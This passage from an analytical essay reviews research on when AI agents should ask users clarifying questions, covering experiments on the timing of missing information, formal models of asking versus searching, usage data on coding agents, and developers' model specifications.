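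This definition of C is too strict if taken literally. If an agent has taken two actions out of two hundred and both depended on the town, its commitment is already 100%. The formula would then give the answer no value, even though the agent would lose at most two actions. Measuring C against all the work the task requires makes more sense. The formula also treats every action as permanent, but an agent can often cancel a hotel room or rewrite a paragraph.

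### Supplying the answer at different points

Gulati and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested these ideas on 84 tasks with a piece of information missing. The agent never got the missing piece in some runs and had it from the start in others. In the rest, a message from the user supplied it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, worded as something the user had forgotten to mention. The agents could not ask for it. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for some tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 each made three attempts in each condition, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

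The tasks came from three collections. MCP-Atlas tasks use software tools and take 6 to 20 actions, TheAgentCompany tasks simulate office work and take 6 to 49, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks involve repairing real programs and take 1 to 121. The scores below are the share of task-model pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| What was missing | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
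|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that knew it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. These tasks usually have one correct approach, so an agent that picks the wrong tools at the start wastes most of its work.

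However, the tasks were so short that the percentages can mislead. In a task of 12 actions, the 10% point falls at the first action and the 30% point at the third. The result is therefore good evidence for settling the goal before doing anything, but it doesn't show that an agent on a 300-step task can safely wait until step 30 to ask, since none of the tasks were that long.

The pattern was much weaker for program repairs. Agents that learned the goal at the 90% point still scored 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any information supplied after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than if they had never received it. The pattern was weaker partly because some repairs took only one action, so all five points fell at the same moment. Rewriting code is probably also easier than recovering from a wrong choice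 of tools.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents can wait until about halfway through a task to get missing inputs. On MCP-Atlas, the evidence for this is a difference between scores of 0.36 and 0.33, which is less than one case in the 28 they tested. Most of the benefit of knowing the input was gone by the 30% point. The program repair results support the conclusion better, since agents that learned the input halfway through scored 0.79, compared with 0.63 for those that never learned it.

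Two other results provide little evidence about timing. On TheAgentCompany, agents with the full request succeeded in only 20% of the cases about goals and 29% of those about inputs, so even a well-timed answer could not have helped much. On MCP-Atlas, knowing the constraints made no difference. Knowing them did help on the program repairs, and the benefit shrank slowly. Performance fell from 0.81 when agents got the information at the 10% point to 0.68 at the 90% point, compared with 0.56 without it.

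Later answers also wasted more work. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero at the 10% point to 22% at the 90% point. Some of those actions were exploration that may have helped the agent later, so the share actually wasted is probably smaller.

### When models choose for themselves

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user questions and let them decide when to use it. Three of the models each did 100 sessions on seven of the office tasks, with something missing each time. A simulated user answered every question correctly.

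| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not reported |

When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked questions, they did so nearly halfway through the task on average, which is late for a question about the goal. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as which first quarter the user meant. Claude asked broader questions, and never more than one. Claude still succeeded more often, but this is weak evidence about the value of their questions because the models differ in many other ways.

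Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That label seems unfair, because the model asked no questions in almost half of its sessions, even though every task had a gap. Some of the gaps were harmless, however, and the agent could have succeeded without asking. It is also hard to tell how much asking late hurt the results, because timing made little difference on these office tasks in the main experiment. Most of the evidence that the questions came too late is from the other collections.

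OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may ask at different times. In REVOIR's tests, more reasoning did not improve models' decisions about asking, so greater ability alone may not make them ask at the right time.

### What to do until the user replies

Suppose the agent asks which town the user meant, and the reply takes as long as 20 steps of work. If the agent waits, it loses 20 steps. If it is 70% sure the user meant Brighton and carries on with Brighton, it has a 30% chance of wasting the 20 steps, so it loses 6 on average. But if each wrong step takes two more to undo, because the agent has to cancel reservations and apologise to hotels, the average loss rises to 0.3 × 60 = 18, almost as much as waiting. The agent loses nothing if it can spend the time on work that doesn't depend on the town, such as finding out which dates suit everyone.

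In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) work out the best policy for an agent that can do such independent work, search existing records for the answer, or ask a person who is only sometimes available. The agent never acts on a guess. In each period it can make one search or do one unit of work. It can also submit a question, carry on while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

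The agent does not know whether the records contain the answer. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and α the chance that one search finds the answer if it is there. After *k* failed searches, Bayes' rule gives the next one a chance of success of

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

If *p* is 60% and α is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance is 21%, and after five it is 2%.

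Consider an agent that has finished everything else and needs only this one answer. Wang and colleagues prove that its best policy depends on two thresholds, both of which count failed searches. One tells the agent when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching while it waits for a reply. After asking, it should search again in any period when the person is unavailable, as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

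In this condition, *c* is the cost of a search, η is the cost to the person of answering, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, and *a* is the chance that the person is available in a given period. A successful search avoids both the need for an answer and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If η and *w* are 1, *a* is 50% and *c* is 0.1, a successful search saves 3 points, so the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed.

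When an agent should ask depends mainly on the penalty for interrupting the person. In the same example, if the penalty is 1.5 points or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if the penalty is 3 points, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Six is one more search than it would make after asking, because a search that succeeds before the agent asks also avoids the interruption.

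An agent can have more reason to ask soon when it has other work to do. Suppose that an interruption, an answer and a period of delay each carry a penalty of 1, a search carries a penalty of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and one search will show whether they do.

| Expected cost | Search first, and ask if that fails | Ask at once, and search if the person is unavailable |
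|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent with no other work searches first, which costs 1.1 for the search and the period it takes. Half the time the search fails, and the agent then interrupts the person, waits two periods on average and gets the answer, which costs another 4. The expected cost is 1.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. The agent with other work does better to ask at once, because it can work while it waits for an answer, but a search would take a period of working time.

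The difference in cost is small, but when the agent with other work asks at once, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The better of two agents may therefore be the one that asks more, so the number of questions alone doesn't show which agent is better.

### Several agents and one person

People increasingly run several agents at once. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that both stop to ask the same person a question. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the person answers one agent, the other has to wait.

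Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based only on a question's own urgency always gives the best order. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't there. With only these two tasks, the person should deal with A first. But if there is a third task, C, which is even less urgent and which only the person can resolve, the person should start with B while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C.

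The exact solution takes too much computation for large groups, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. It calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person, and counts that delay against any decision to ask. In simulations with three or four tasks, the approximation came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, but it reduced the cost by only 1.1% compared with an otherwise identical policy that ignored the other agents. With 48 tasks, it reduced the cost by 12.1%.

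Another test of coordination used a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to handle groups of four purchases. For each purchase, it had to choose the cheapest supplier who could deliver by a deadline the buyer had not stated. The person the agents could ask was a script that always gave the right answer. The agents chose correctly every time. Coordination made little or no difference when the person was always available. It saved 11% when the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were costly, although the result varied widely across the ten groups of purchases.

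Real answers can also go out of date. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that agents on long projects work from stored plans and notes, which can stay the same while their significance changes. A file may still list a hotel for twelve after half the group has decided to join by video. They suggest that people and agents check their understanding again when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. This advice draws on two research teams and the researchers' own project, and nobody has tested it yet. But it makes sense for an agent to consider confirming a settled goal again before a large or expensive step, even if it asked about the goal at the start.

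### How often coding agents ask in practice

Most of the data on real use comes from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, accounted for about 69% of the sessions. It stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between consecutive user messages. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. They followed about 46% of their requests with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work.

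Baumann and colleagues read this as a sign that agents' independence may be growing faster than their ability to tell when they need help. The figures are consistent with that but don't establish it. Many of the users' complaints were about plain programming errors, which a question beforehand would not have prevented. Half of all turns also lasted less than about 20 seconds. In turns that short, a user can correct a wrong guess almost as easily as answer a question, so acting first is often sensible. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and a wrong assumption at the start of one could waste most of an hour.

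Users seem to know when a correction is most useful. Claude Code can present a plan before doing the work. That step makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions, yet it was the agent's last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Many users evidently wait for the plan and step in before the agent changes any code. This fits the finding that information about the goal helps most at the start. It also makes the plan a good place for an agent to state its assumptions, because if they appear only in the final summary, the user finds out after the work is done.

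Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results for the same product. In 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

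Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find so many fewer questions than Anthropic had. The two groups looked at different users in different months. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the recording software. The two may also have counted different things. When Anthropic had Claude classify its own reasons for stopping, these were the most common:

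| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In only about half of these stops was the agent mainly trying to find out what the user wanted, either by offering a choice or by clarifying a request. By contrast, an agent that needs a password to open a file has to stop no matter how well it understands its user.

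New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This depends on the user being there to watch, so it suits a programmer at a desk better than someone who leaves the agent to work alone.

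### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the spec's guidelines. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wanted the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate.

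Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. OpenAI's 2025 wording is closer to the value-of-information rule, because it starts from the actions that an answer might change. Ambiguity alone is a poor reason to ask. "Clean up my desktop" leaves open whether to sort the files by date or by type, but the user can easily reverse either choice. The agent has a better reason to ask whether it may delete files, because a deletion can be hard to undo.

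OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use context, including conversations, memories and other evidence, to work out what people want. Such evidence can replace some questions, as last year's invoices did for the price of a room, but it can also lead an agent to act on an old preference for an hour before anyone notices.

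Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Whether to interrupt someone in the middle of a long task is often a difficult case. For example, an agent told to ask "when appropriate" still has to decide whether a 20% chance of having the wrong town justifies messaging someone at lunch.

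The models' behaviour does not always match these aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in fewer than a quarter of the sessions in which Gulati and colleagues had left something out. The rules quoted here also give no guidance on when to ask, which is where the experiments have the most to add. A more specific rule would be "Ask about the goal before you start, and look for missing inputs before you ask about them", and developers could test whether their models follow it.

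Irreversible steps need a separate rule, because an agent can be confident about the goal and still be wrong. Confirming them need not take much of the user's time. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that confirmed every such action would stop once or twice in a task of 200 steps. The rate may be higher in other kinds of work, though, because nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where earlier versions can usually be restored. The agent organising the meeting has twelve train tickets to buy and twelve invitations to send. It can leave these until last, after holding the rooms and drafting the messages, and have a single list ready for approval when the user gets back from lunch.
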